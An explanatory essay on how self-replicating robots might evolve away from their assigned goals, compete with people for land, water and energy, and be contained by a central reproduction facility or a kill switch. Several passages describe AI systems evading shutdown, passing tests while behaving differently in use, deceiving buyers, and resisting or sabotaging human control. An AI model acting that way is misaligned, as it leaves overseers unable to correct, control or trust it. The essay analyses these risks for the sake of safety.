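Reproduction could replace a robot population's original goal if the copies differed in their goals and passed those differences on. Robots that put more effort into copying themselves would leave more offspring, which would inherit the tendency. This could happen without anyone choosing the new goal or the robots reasoning their way to it. However, software is easy to copy exactly, and if all the robots have the same goal, selection cannot favor one goal over another. In experiments with small self-copying language models, some populations evolved to stop varying.

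### From an assigned goal to reproduction

Van Hateren (2015) makes the fullest argument for this kind of drift in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*. He was trying to explain how a symbol could mean something to a machine itself and not only to its users, and his answer starts from biology and has two loops.

In the reproductive loop, agents produce offspring with small changes. An agent's true fitness is its expected rate of reproduction, which changes from moment to moment, falling when resources are scarce and reaching zero when the agent dies. Agents that suit their surroundings become common, and they don't need to have goals for this to happen.

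The second loop runs inside each agent. An agent has no direct access to its true fitness, which depends on everything around it, so it forms an estimate from its senses and its internal state. The estimate then controls how much the agent varies, roughly as

variation ∝ 1 / estimated fitness

Under this rule, an agent that expects one offspring a year would vary four times as much as an agent that expects four. The variation can be mutations in an agent's offspring or changes in its own behaviour as it learns.

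An agent stays close to what works while it is doing well. If it starts doing badly, carrying on as before will probably end in extinction, so a random change is worth the risk. Many such changes make matters worse, which lowers the agent's estimate of how well it is doing and causes still more change, until it dies or finds something better by chance. Taking the risk helps on average because a rare success can multiply exponentially. An agent that can foresee the effect of a change doesn't need to rely on chance.

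An agent's estimate of its fitness can be wrong, but lineages with very poor estimates die out. The survivors' overall goal is therefore high estimated fitness. Everything else they pursue is a sub-goal, which they can drop when it stops helping them to reproduce.

Engineers could replace the fitness estimate with a goal of their own, such as moving quickly. Slow robots would then vary a lot and fast ones very little. This could work as long as people decided which robots to copy. But if the robots reproduced by themselves, the fastest would not necessarily leave the most offspring. The goal would also change, because it is part of the robot's structure. By chance, some changes would make the goal a better guide to reproduction, and the robots that inherited them would become more common. Van Hateren concludes that the assigned goal would turn into a fitness estimate, "gradually, but inevitably".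 He expects this to take much longer in an insect-like agent than in an intelligent one, because intelligence requires the ability to keep changing sub-goals.

The drift would stop if designers could isolate the goal from change. Van Hateren considers this conceivable in a machine but doubts that it could be sustained. Designers could keep the goal in a locked file while the robot's skills change, but this would protect only the goal's wording. If what a robot classified as "farmland" changed as it learned, the same rule could permit different behaviour.

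Building such agents would require three things that engineers did not have: machines that gather their own materials and energy and reproduce, a structure that can keep evolving indefinitely, and a working fitness estimate. Van Hateren predicts that if engineers succeeded, the machines would sometimes multiply exponentially, which he calls a plague, and sometimes die out in waves. They would also waste resources and compete with people, so he concludes there would be compelling reasons not to build them.

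In a footnote he considers managing such machines like farm animals, with people controlling their reproduction. He thinks this would work for simple machines, but that machines able to reason with symbols would presumably resist it and might sabotage the goals people gave them. He adds that forcing them would presumably be unethical too.

Van Hateren has tested the second loop in evolutionary simulations, but the prediction about robots rests on reasoning. The prediction also doesn't require his whole theory, because the reproductive loop alone would shift goals towards reproduction, as long as goals varied and copies inherited them. The second loop would mainly speed up this shift, especially when the robots were doing badly.

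*Robot Evolution*, a paper on the ethics of evolving physical robots, argues that robots with only animal-level intelligence could do significant harm. As with ants and wasps, their numbers and cooperation could matter more than the abilities of any one robot.

### How fast a variant spreads

Suppose that one robot in a thousand has an altered goal and that robots of this kind multiply 5% more per generation than the rest. At the start there is one variant for every 999 ordinary robots, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. The two groups are equal when

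(1/999) · 1.05ⁿ = 1, so n = ln 999 / ln 1.05 ≈ 142 generations

After another 142 generations, the ordinary robots are down to one in a thousand. This table repeats the calculation for other advantages.

| Advantage per generation | Generations until equal | At one generation a year | At one generation a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 694 | 694 years | 13 years |
| 5% | 142 | 142 years | under 3 years |
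| 50% | 17 | 17 years | 4 months |
| 100% | 10 | 10 years | 10 weeks |

Software experiments show the same pattern. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* describes Avida, a platform where self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time and the faster replicator comes to dominate.

In a robot population that makes useful goods, a variant could gain a 100% advantage by making only more robots. If the robots split their spare work equally between making steel and building more robots, a variant that stopped making steel could put twice as much work into reproduction. Its numbers would quadruple in the time the others took to double.

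The size of the advantage determines whether drift would matter while the population was still expanding. If each doubling is one generation, a variant with a 5% advantage would grow only from 0.1% to about 0.2% of the population over the about 17 doublings from 10,000 robots to a billion. The robots could spread across a continent with their assigned goal almost intact. But the variant that gave up steel would make up about nine-tenths of the population by the time there were a billion robots.

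Weekly generations are plausible only for software, since the shortest estimates of the doubling time for machines of ordinary size are about three months. At that rate, 142 generations would take 35 years. Even a weekly software update would not count as a generation if it replaced the program on every robot at once, because selection needs different versions to run side by side, with the more successful ones spreading to more robots.

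### Competition between developers

Selection can act on robots even if they do not control their own reproduction. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between governments would be enough to drive it. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others.

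AI systems already differ from one another, and buyers choose some more often than others. According to Hendrycks, the condition about resemblance doesn't require reproduction in the ordinary sense. Developers can base a new system on an old one, reuse its training data, or imitate a competitor's product, just as ideas pass from one generation to the next without exact copying.

His next step is that this competition rewards selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. He gives several reasons:

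- An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than an AI told "don't break the law", so it will sometimes get better results.
- Operators are more likely to switch off a system that is easy to switch off than one that their daily work depends on.
- A system can win customers by being useful, but also by only appearing useful.
- Systems that gain influence and resources are better at the tasks their owners set, so owners will use more of them.

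Two mining companies might use robots that draw water from the same villages. One company's robots stop when a well runs low, and the other's keep drawing. The second company produces cheaper copper, earns more and buys more robots. Its competitor can copy its settings or lose business. The careless setting can become common without any robot wanting anything, and one developer can't prevent this by building considerate robots if others build inconsiderate ones.

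Hendrycks expects the process to accelerate as AI systems take over designing their successors. Generations would become much shorter, and the systems least bound by their original instructions would improve fastest and drift furthest from those instructions.

He defines selfishness so broadly that an AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed is often behaving selfishly, even if it doesn't intend to. Selfishness in this sense is easy to predict because almost any successful product has it. Predicting it doesn't show that the winning systems would evade control or take resources by force, which depends on what buyers, courts and governments reward and punish.

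### Breeders and strays

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that these are only minimum requirements for Darwinian evolution, which comes in degrees. In the standard cases, small differences pass from parent to offspring and nobody plans the result. AI developers choose what to copy for a purpose, redesign whole systems at once and borrow ideas from competitors. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication. Breeders have selected animals severely for thousands of years and often produced docile ones, so harsh competition need not favour aggression.

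They do agree with Hendrycks that selection could make very intelligent AI systems dangerous if they "went feral", reproducing without human supervision. The robot scenario assumes this kind of reproduction, so the comparison with domestication is reassuring only about the period before unsupervised reproduction starts.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, warned in a 2026 paper on evolvable AI that an efficient self-replicating AI system would sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*. They doubt that animal breeding is a reassuring precedent, because farmers selected animals for traits such as milk and fur, which had little effect on whether people could control them, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, the advantage that lets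 people control animals.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that developers have spent decades selecting chess programs for ability without making them harder to control. The example does show that skill and a wish to dominate are separate. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas a robot that runs a mine can also cut fences and divert rivers.

The three scientists also think that once anyone can download and modify a model, the process looks more like ecology than selective breeding, because users, competitors and criminals all influence which versions spread. Boudry answers that thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without a central plan. Because they wanted different things, he says, their choices were less likely to converge on a single dangerous type. This is persuasive for traits that only some buyers want, but less so for traits that help a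 system spread whoever is choosing, such as performing better in demonstrations than in use.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex systems can only test how those systems behave. Such tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure, and a breeder who tested every new robot design thoroughly enough to rule out such failures would fall behind a breeder who didn't. A design that behaved well only during tests could pass any number of them.

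Boudry thinks selection currently works against deception, because AI companies retrain models that display it. He still finds it plausible that some systems will eventually reproduce in the wild, and agrees that each incomplete attempt to remove them would favour the copies that were hardest to find, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side wins for good.

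Both sides therefore treat the loss of human control over reproduction as the dangerous change, but it may be hard to tell when a system has reached that point. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeding and open competition has no measurable threshold, and propose that risk assessments include one.

Selection might also tie machines more closely to people. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) imagines that parents pass the algorithms of their personal AI devices on to their children's devices. A device that helped its user's family to thrive would have more successors, so people and devices could evolve into partners. This requires offspring to inherit the interactions that affect both partners' fitness. Robots that sold steel to people and bought parts from them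 would have a looser tie. Robots that supplied all their own needs would have none, and being useful to people would then use up resources without helping the robots reproduce.

### The objection from exact copying

Evolution by natural selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. Boudry and Friederich note that DNA copying in animals and plants makes at most about one error per ten billion letters, which is enough to supply variation. They list most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution, because the viruses spread at different rates but don't mutate. A robot's software could resemble those viruses, because the robot could reject a damaged copy and request another. It could detect almost any accidental change with a checksum, a short number calculated from a file.

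Networking strengthens the objection. Boudry and Friederich argue that when individuals share improvements across family lines, the lines are no longer separate and natural selection weakens. Robots that use fleet learning share improvements constantly. If one robot discovers a faster way to weld, all the others soon use it, so its own offspring gain no special advantage.

Copying errors are not the only source of variation. Engineers deliberately make different versions, and robots could too if they designed their successors. An agent can also change after it is copied. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists as a central risk that an agent's goals may drift from what people intended as it keeps learning. Even with fixed weights, an agent that stores its experiences can learn to exploit loopholes in its own feedback. Two robots that left the factory with identical software could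 therefore behave differently a year later. Selection could act on that difference only if the robots passed their stored experience to their offspring.

### Language models that reproduce

Arend Hintze, an artificial life researcher at Dalarna University in Sweden, has tested what happens when language models reproduce with and without errors. In the Fudan University experiments, AI systems copied their own weight files. According to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), such a system replicates but does not evolve, because its copies are perfect. Hintze tested three other ways of reproducing.

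| How the model reproduces | Size of model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a description from which a computer trains a new model | Up to 1.2 million weights | Evolves, but whatever selection ignores decays |
| Copies its weights with random changes | 10,761 weights | Dies out, stops varying, or improves slightly |
| Teaches a new model with its own output | 0.6 billion weights | Passes on the description well and its knowledge poorly |

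The first method follows von Neumann's design, and mutations are the errors the model makes when writing out the description. In three generations of a model with 1.2 million weights, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. The other 17 contained errors, all fatal because the description was almost entirely computer code. When Hintze added text with no function, a harmless change in it passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring, which confirmed that the models could inherit variation.

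He then took 100 models deliberately made bad at copying themselves and let them compete for a fixed amount of computing. Over 16 generations, selection made them better copiers and so reduced variation, raising the share of offspring that were exact copies from 5.5% to 92%.

An earlier version of this experiment chose parents by how few resources they used to copy themselves, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 places in the 17th generation. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. A robot company that rewarded its factories for the number of robots they built, without checking that the robots worked, could get a similar result.

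The findings most relevant to goals come from single lines of descent. In one line, the model carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, which it could recall but which did not affect whether it reproduced. After 300 generations, 26 of the facts had changed in the description, and the model answered 84 of 100 questions correctly. Another line carried a program for catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and selection depended on how well it played. The program went from near-random play to a perfect score in 107 generations.

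If following a rule that protected farmland didn't help a robot reproduce, copying errors would gradually corrupt the rule, even if breaking it brought no advantage. If the rule also slowed reproduction, selection would remove it faster. To preserve it, someone would have to check it in every generation or copy it exactly.

Using the second method, in which models copied their weights with random changes, Hintze ran 400 populations for up to 5,000 generations at four mutation rates. Their average score at catching blocks rose from 50% to no more than 60%. At the highest rate, most populations died out as harmful changes accumulated. Twelve others survived because a mutation, which arose separately in each, disabled the instruction that altered the weights. Models with this mutation had an advantage because their offspring were identical copies, with no new fatal errors. Hintze ran 80 more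 populations in which identical copies could not reproduce, and all of them died out.

For the third method, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, a small but real language model from Alibaba, as the parent. A new model trained on two billion tokens, or word fragments, of the parent's output. It learned to reproduce the description almost perfectly, but on standard tests it recovered only about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing. The process took two days on a data-centre chip ($100 to $200 in rental) or three days on a consumer graphics card. Hintze tested only one generation and expects each further one to lose more. He considers a population of good copies not yet feasible, although cheaper computing could change that.

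These results support the objection from exact copying, and also suggest that selection can favour exact copying where it is available. However, the models were very small. Those that evolved had less than a thousandth as many weights as a typical robot model, and their environment supplied the computing power and did the training. Robots facing changing ores, weather and competitors might gain more from varying than these models did.

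Hintze also left one method untested, in which a model copies its weights exactly and then trains the copy further on data that is inherited with variation. This could add variation while keeping copying easy. Fleet learning is similar, but one central computer usually trains a single version for all the robots. If separate groups of robots trained their own versions, and the versions that built the most robots spread, the population could evolve without any copying errors.

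### Identical software in different bodies

Even if every robot had exactly the same software, including the goal, their bodies would still differ, because no two castings are identical and parts wear at different rates. These differences could accumulate through selection only if offspring inherited them. If every plant works from the same digital design, a robot with a slightly long arm builds robots with arms of the standard length, apart from new manufacturing variation.

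The robots' bodies could evolve if errors passed from machine to machine. A lathe with an inaccurate screw might cut inaccurate screws for the next lathe. Factories might also change the design to suit local ores and pass the changed version to the factories they build. Most successful changes, such as a lighter frame or a motor that needs less copper, would probably be harmless to people in themselves.

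But a robot's behaviour depends on its sensors as well as its software. If the shared goal penalised taking farmland and the robots recognised farmland with a camera, an inherited flaw that made crops look like bare soil would remove the penalty in practice. If the extra land let the flawed robots multiply 5% more per generation than the others, they would grow from one in a thousand to half of the population in 142 generations. Every robot would still have the same goal, so an inspector who compared only their software would find nothing wrong.

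Shared learning could correct this flaw or spread it. Robots with good cameras could report that a field was not bare soil, and the network could recalibrate the others. But a fleet that learns by imitating successful attempts might learn from the flawed robots because they produced more. Robots with good cameras would then start taking farmland too.

Even if every robot in a fleet is an exact copy, fleets can still differ from one another. Suppose ten companies each ran a million robots, with identical software within each fleet but a different goal for each company. The fleet whose goal best suited expansion could outgrow the others without any mutation. This selection would end once one fleet had displaced the rest, because exact copying would produce no new variants. The surviving goal would still be one that a company had written, but it might be the one with the fewest protections for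 people.

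## What resources could people lose access to?

People could lose land, water, energy and the income that pays for food. A growing robot population could use these resources directly, damage the environment people depend on, or push up prices after human work has lost its value. Running a billion robots would take about a seventh of the electricity the world used in 2025, and the industry supporting them could need far more. Loss of income would require the least misbehaviour, because robots or their owners could outbid people without breaking any law.

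### Taking land, water and materials

A new robot factory needs a site, water, a power line and the output of several mines. Whoever builds it can buy these from willing owners, obtain them from a government or take them without permission. Tenants, herders and villagers who share a well are most at risk of losing access, because they depend on land or water they do not legally own. If a government lets robots mine a valley, a family that has always grazed goats there may lose its living without compensation. Landowners are also at risk if the robots ignore the law.

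Owners could interrupt this process early on by refusing to sell, planning authorities by refusing permission, and grid operators by refusing a connection. Police could also clear machines from sites they have no right to use, at least while there are few machines. These refusals work only if the robots or their owners obey or someone can enforce them.

### Power for a billion robots

Suppose that a billion robots use an average of 500 watts each, day and night. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so together they use

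1,000,000,000 × 500 W × 8,760 h = 4,380 TWh a year

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, so the robots would need about nine times as much. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*, report a higher figure for data centres, 788 TWh, from the Energy Institute, a professional body. By that count, the robots would use between five and six times as much as data centres.

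World electricity demand was 31,779 TWh in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), so a billion robots would use about 14% of it. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that demand grew by 849 TWh that year. At that pace, the world would add enough supply for a billion robots in just over five years, if all the extra power went to them.

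The 500-watt figure is an assumption. Humanoids use power even when standing still because they have to keep their balance (*Humanoid Factors*, 2026), and heavy work takes more. *Leading the Pack*, a review of batteries for humanoids, mentions factory robots that needed fresh battery packs throughout ten-hour shifts. A large mining excavator can draw hundreds of kilowatts, so a population with many such machines would average much more than 500 watts per robot.

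Making the robots also takes energy, and reliable figures for this are scarce. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes that extracting and processing raw materials accounts for a large part of a product's energy use, and that the choice of material makes a big difference. The manufacturer ABB says that more than 70% of the carbon footprint of its customers' robots comes from the electricity they use in operation, according to IFR's *ABB Robotics leads global effort to standardize measurement*. If energy use divides in the same way, everything else, including manufacture, takes at most three-sevenths as much energy as operation:

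4,380 TWh × 30/70 ≈ 1,880 TWh a year

That would bring the total to about 6,260 TWh, or a fifth of world electricity demand. This is a rough upper limit for a population that only replaces worn-out robots. ABB's figure is self-reported, measures carbon rather than energy, and covers industrial robots rather than humanoids.

A growing population needs more energy because it has to build additional robots. If robots last ten years, then by the same ratio, making each one could take up to 19 megawatt-hours. A population that grew from half a billion to a billion in a single year would need up to 9,400 TWh to build the new robots, more than twice what it takes to run a billion of them. Spread over five years, the same growth would need about 1,900 TWh a year. Fast growth would therefore put much more pressure on people's energy supply than you would expect from the final number of robots alone.

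The robots' own consumption matters much less than the amount of industry they run, and these figures leave out most of the mines, factories and power stations that a self-replicating population would have to build. The earlier estimate of waste heat allowed 10 kilowatts for each robot and its share of industry. At that rate, a billion robots would use 87,600 TWh a year, nearly three times the world's electricity and about half of the 600 exajoules of total energy that Evans and Nam report for 2025.

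Powering a billion robots would not require much of the Earth's surface. If a square kilometre of solar panels yields 100 gigawatt-hours a year, generating 4,380 TWh a year takes about 44,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Denmark, and 87,600 TWh takes an area somewhat larger than Turkey. Deserts could hold either. A billion robots could still cause serious local shortages by settling near existing power lines, ports and rivers, where people already live. The robot population would have to keep doubling well beyond a billion before people everywhere ran short of land.

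### Damage to the environment

People can also lose the use of resources they still own. A robot-run mine might lower the water table under a farm 20 kilometres away, or a smelter might contaminate the river that irrigates it. Either could leave the farmer unable to grow crops on the land. Robots whose goals don't include protecting the farm would have no reason to prevent this unless someone made them pay for the damage.

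The largest resource people could lose is a stable climate. Coal plants release roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so generating 4,380 TWh a year from coal would emit more than four billion tonnes annually, about twelve times the 350 million tonnes the IEA projects for data centres in 2035. Solar power would avoid nearly all of those emissions, and according to Ember, clean sources covered the whole increase in world electricity demand in 2025. But a robot population that grew faster than solar capacity could might keep coal plants running longer. The robots would also need steel and cement, and the *Roadmap* links rising demand for such materials to higher industrial emissions in China and India.

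Robots' owners could prevent much of this by buying clean power and treating waste, and regulators could require them to do so. But the people harmed often live downstream, in another country or decades later, and have little influence over the polluter. Industry run by people is somewhat restrained because its managers and workers drink the same water as their neighbours, but a robot population that needed no workers would lack that restraint. It might tolerate air and water that people could not, while still protecting its machinery from corrosion and dust.

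Forecasts of this damage are weak. *Critical Review of Climate and Resource Costs and Benefits of Machinery* predicts that autonomous machines and service robots will increase demand for equipment, but describes gaps in what researchers know about how much the world will need.

### When people cannot pay

Most people pay for food and housing with their wages. If robots do the same work for less, wages fall. If the robots also need land and energy, land and energy prices rise. People can then lose access to food and housing without anyone breaking a law or taking anything by force.

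In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz describe a race for resources between people and AI entities that nobody owns. To survive and multiply, people need food and housing, while AI needs energy, silicon and aluminium. In their scenario, AI gets steadily better at turning resources into more AI, while human biology hardly changes. Korinek and Stiglitz call the result a return to the world of Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that the food supply limits the size of a population.

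In the first stage of this race, people without the skills that an AI-dominated economy needs lose income, but humanity as a whole gains, because trade with the highly productive AI entities brings large benefits and the entities mostly compete for things of little direct use to people, such as silicon. As the entities multiply, they start to compete for land and energy, whose prices rise beyond what people can afford. The population could shrink simply because too few couples felt able to give children the space and education they wanted. Korinek and Stiglitz do not expect mass starvation. They say that following the argument takes some suspension of disbelief, and they give no date or probability.

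In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result without assuming that any AI system seeks power. Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do, and each replacement makes sense to the company making it. They point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy and that about 60% of its output goes to pay for labour. Such an economy serves people largely because it needs them as workers and customers. Once it no longer needs them, producers have less reason to supply what people want.

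Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs although total output is high. They might be outcompeted for land, energy and raw materials, or lose the supply chains that serve them because selling to machines is more profitable, even while entertainment is nearly free. The robot scenario requires absolute disempowerment, which could be hard to see coming if a long period of relative disempowerment with strong economic growth came first.

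The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that governments would let it happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could well interrupt that progress, since angry voters might demand taxes on robots or a halt to building them. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that companies that profit from automation would use their money to influence politics, and that states funded by taxes on AI profits would depend less on their citizens. Their argument is plausible for a slow transition in which each step seems tolerable, but less convincing if millions of people lose their incomes within a few years and can still vote, strike and block roads.

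### Comparative advantage

Many economists doubt that better machines would make human work worthless. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work that involves giving up the least. In his example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can earn $1,000 from an hour of a doctor's work or $2,000 from an hour of an engineer's. A human doctor produces only $200 of value in that hour. It still makes sense to leave the medical work to her, because using the AI for it would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

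The principle is correct, but it guarantees only that both sides can gain from trade. Suppose a robot can assemble ten motors or carry ten loads in an hour, while a person can carry one load an hour but needs ten hours to assemble a motor. The robot gives up one motor for every load it carries, while the person gives up only a tenth of a motor. Both gain if the person carries loads and receives, say, half a motor for each. In an eight-hour day the person earns four motors, instead of the 0.8 they could make alone. The robot's owner would give at most eight motors for that day's work, because the robot could carry the same loads in the time it takes to assemble eight motors.

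Now suppose that feeding one person takes one plot of land and that farming has no other costs. If robots have no use for the plot, it might rent for three motors a day, and the worker can afford to eat. If solar panels on the plot would power robots that produce ten motors a day, the landowner will not rent it to a farmer for less than ten. A day's food then costs more than the highest daily wage anyone would pay.

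| Situation | Usual daily wage | Highest possible wage | Price of a day's food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots do not need the plot | 4 motors | 8 motors | 3 motors |
| Robots need the plot for power | 4 motors | 8 motors | 10 motors |
| As above, and robots become twice as good at both tasks | 4 motors | 8 motors | 20 motors |
| As above, but robots become twice as good at assembly only | 8 motors | 16 motors | 20 motors |

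The last row represents Smith's reply to people who say AI will become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. As AI's best use becomes more valuable, so does the human work that frees it for that use. In this example the wage doubles, but so does the price of food, and the usual wage still buys only 40% of what the worker needs.

Smith accepts that this could happen. After cars appeared, horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but the land and human effort needed to keep them earned more in other uses, and their numbers collapsed. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he wrote that the real economic danger is AI taking too much land and energy, and he favoured some legal limit on data centres. His critics make related points. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who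 wants one, or pay above any particular level. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that comparative advantage does not determine who receives the gains.

The remaining disagreement is about what would limit the number of machines. Smith thinks the limit may be computing power, which people do not need to live. Because chip plants are expensive and hard to build, AI might never become numerous enough to compete seriously for food and fuel. That would keep workers in the first row of the table. However, this limit would protect people from self-replicating robots only as long as the robots depend on a slow outside supply of chips. If they could make their own chips quickly, they would next run short of energy and sites, which people also need.

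### Ownership and cheaper goods

Falling wages would matter much less to people who owned the robots or the land. In the example, a worker who owned one plot would not go hungry when land prices rose, because they could grow food on it or rent it out for ten motors and buy food. Shared ownership of the robots could protect people in a similar way. Binder's robot, which replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock, brings in $720 a day. If eight billion people owned a billion such robots equally, each person would initially receive $90 a day before costs, though competition among so many robots would soon reduce this.

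Ownership is very unequal, and many people own neither land nor shares. Governments could offset this with taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz show that if machines can replace workers completely, the long-run gains go to whatever cannot be reproduced, such as land. Taxing land does not reduce the amount of land, so a government can tax those gains and compensate workers without shrinking the economy. If there were two plots for every person in the example, a 30% tax on land rents would raise six motors a day per person. Added to the wage of four, that would be just enough to buy food.

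For a world with AI entities that nobody owns, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest stronger protection. Governments could ban people from selling their land to the entities, give everyone a permanent right to a certain amount of energy, or pay an income that rises with the prices of both. A ban on sales might be necessary because the entities could outbid any human buyer, and people might sell and then spend the money. These measures would work only if governments could still enforce property rights. Korinek and Stiglitz compare people facing a far superior intelligence to a two-year-old trying to assert ownership against adults. Even if the robots were less capable than that, shares in a company would be worth little if its robots had stopped following its orders.

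Robots would also make many goods cheaper. For example, a household that spends $600 a month on housing, food and heating and $400 on everything else would save $360 a month if robots cut the cost of everything else by 90%. A 60% rise in the price of housing, food and heating would cancel that saving. Whether people were better or worse off would therefore depend on how much robots added to both the supply of necessities and the demand for them.

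Energy could become cheaper even with many more machines. Ember reports that world solar generation rose more than tenfold between 2015 and 2025, and that battery costs fell by 45% in 2025. Robots that could build solar farms would speed this up. They could also build greenhouses and desalination plants, if somebody directed them to. Land in a particular city or river valley is much harder to add, so people who rent there would probably be the first to lose access. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from lost jobs to unaffordable basic needs, and concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would have to happen after the AI is in use, by making sure that people's needs are met.

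### Would machines leave people a small share?

Advanced machines might not leave the Earth alone just because the solar system contains far more energy and material than people use. This abundance is a common reason for optimism, but Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against relying on it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024). He imagines machines building a shell around the Sun to collect all its light. Leaving a hole for the Earth would lose them about one part in two billion of their energy. The same fraction of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, and he does not send $77 to everyone who would like it, although he could easily afford to send it to any one of them.

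Yudkowsky thinks people could not buy the sunlight either. They would have to offer something the machines valued more than the light and could not get for less elsewhere. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 in exchange for a biscuit.

Yudkowsky disputes the suggestion that the machines might be content with a few gigawatts. He argues that an AI company would regard such an unambitious system as a failure and build another, and that even a lazy AI might find it easiest to meet its goal by building a successor that is not lazy. Some people reply that the machines would care about people as parents care about children. He treats this as a separate claim that needs its own defence, because the size of the solar system does not support it. In a discussion of the essay under the title *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, readers criticised his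 gibes at opponents, but at least some accepted his narrow point about the size of the solar system.

The argument holds only if the machines care nothing at all about people. If sparing the Earth means giving up one part in two billion of the Sun's output, even a slight preference for human survival would be enough to make them spare it. Yudkowsky himself notes that 800 gigawatts would power every human body, if something wanted to keep us alive.

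Robots confined to the Earth would give up much more by leaving resources to people than robots that could leave it. The electricity that the world used in 2025 would run more than seven billion robots at 500 watts each. One billion robots that left all of it to people and built their own supply would give up a lot of quick growth, so a slight concern for people might not be enough to restrain them. Robots with room to expand in deserts or at sea would give up less by leaving people alone, but they would still be tempted to take the best sites first.

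### The scramble for power and chips

AI developers already compete with other users for electricity and equipment. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, about 3% of world demand and nearly twice their use in 2025. The worst shortages are of specific inputs. Developers are competing for grid connections, transformers and turbines, and orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. In the United States, some developers are planning their own gas-fired power stations because connecting to the grid takes too long. High-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, has been in short supply for months, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

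These shortages support parts of both sides of the argument. The lack of memory chips fits Smith's view that limits specific to computing could hold AI back before it uses up the energy people need. The queues for grid connections show that AI can also compete for things that homes and other industries want. Neither shortage has so far deprived people in general of electricity. Data centres account for only about 2% of demand, though according to Evans and Nam they accounted for 15% of the growth in demand in 2025.

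Higher demand for electricity can raise or lower other customers' bills. The IEA explains that where a grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower average costs by sharing the expense of power stations and lines. Where supply is tight, new data centres can force expensive investment, and regulators decide how much of it other customers pay for.

People make all the important decisions in the competition for electricity and sites. Executives choose to build data centres, investors finance them, utilities ration connections, and residents sometimes block projects. The shortages are therefore evidence that demand from profitable AI can grow faster than industry can expand supply, but they give little indication of how robots acting for themselves would compete.

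## Could people limit or stop robot reproduction?

People could stop a robot population from reproducing if they controlled something every new robot needed and were willing to withhold it. Engineers have proposed several such controls, mostly for lunar factories or microscopic machines, but nobody has tried them on a working population of replicators. Most controls slow growth or add costs, which gives competitors a reason to drop them. The main AI and robot rules of 2026 cover self-copying software and the safety of individual machines, but not machines that build more machines.

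### A single place to reproduce

*Robot Evolution*, by the artificial evolution researcher Ágoston Eiben and three colleagues, describes three risks. The first is multiplication. Robots that reproduce too fast could use up local space, energy or water, even if no single robot is dangerous. The second is maladaptation, in which selecting robots for how well they do a task favours harmful methods, such as pulling down houses to get stone. The third is domination. Robots that surpassed people in intellect, strength or emotional stability might start arranging human life, perhaps kindly, as parents do for a child.

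Limiting the number of robots directly addresses multiplication. It helps less with maladaptation, since ten robots can pull down a house, and even less with domination, since a few machines could dominate if everyone followed their advice.

The main proposal in *Robot Evolution* is to let robots reproduce only in a central facility. Computers could still combine and vary the robots' designs, but only the facility would build bodies from them. Its staff could reject a dangerous design before building it, test each new robot before release and limit how many they made per day. If they released 100 robots a day and each lasted ten years, the population would never exceed about 365,000.

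The facility would also have a kill switch, which would stop the production of new robots but leave existing ones running. In a population that has doubled every year, about half the robots are less than a year old. If each robot lasts ten years, about half the population will still be working nine years after someone presses the switch. People would need another way to disable the existing robots.

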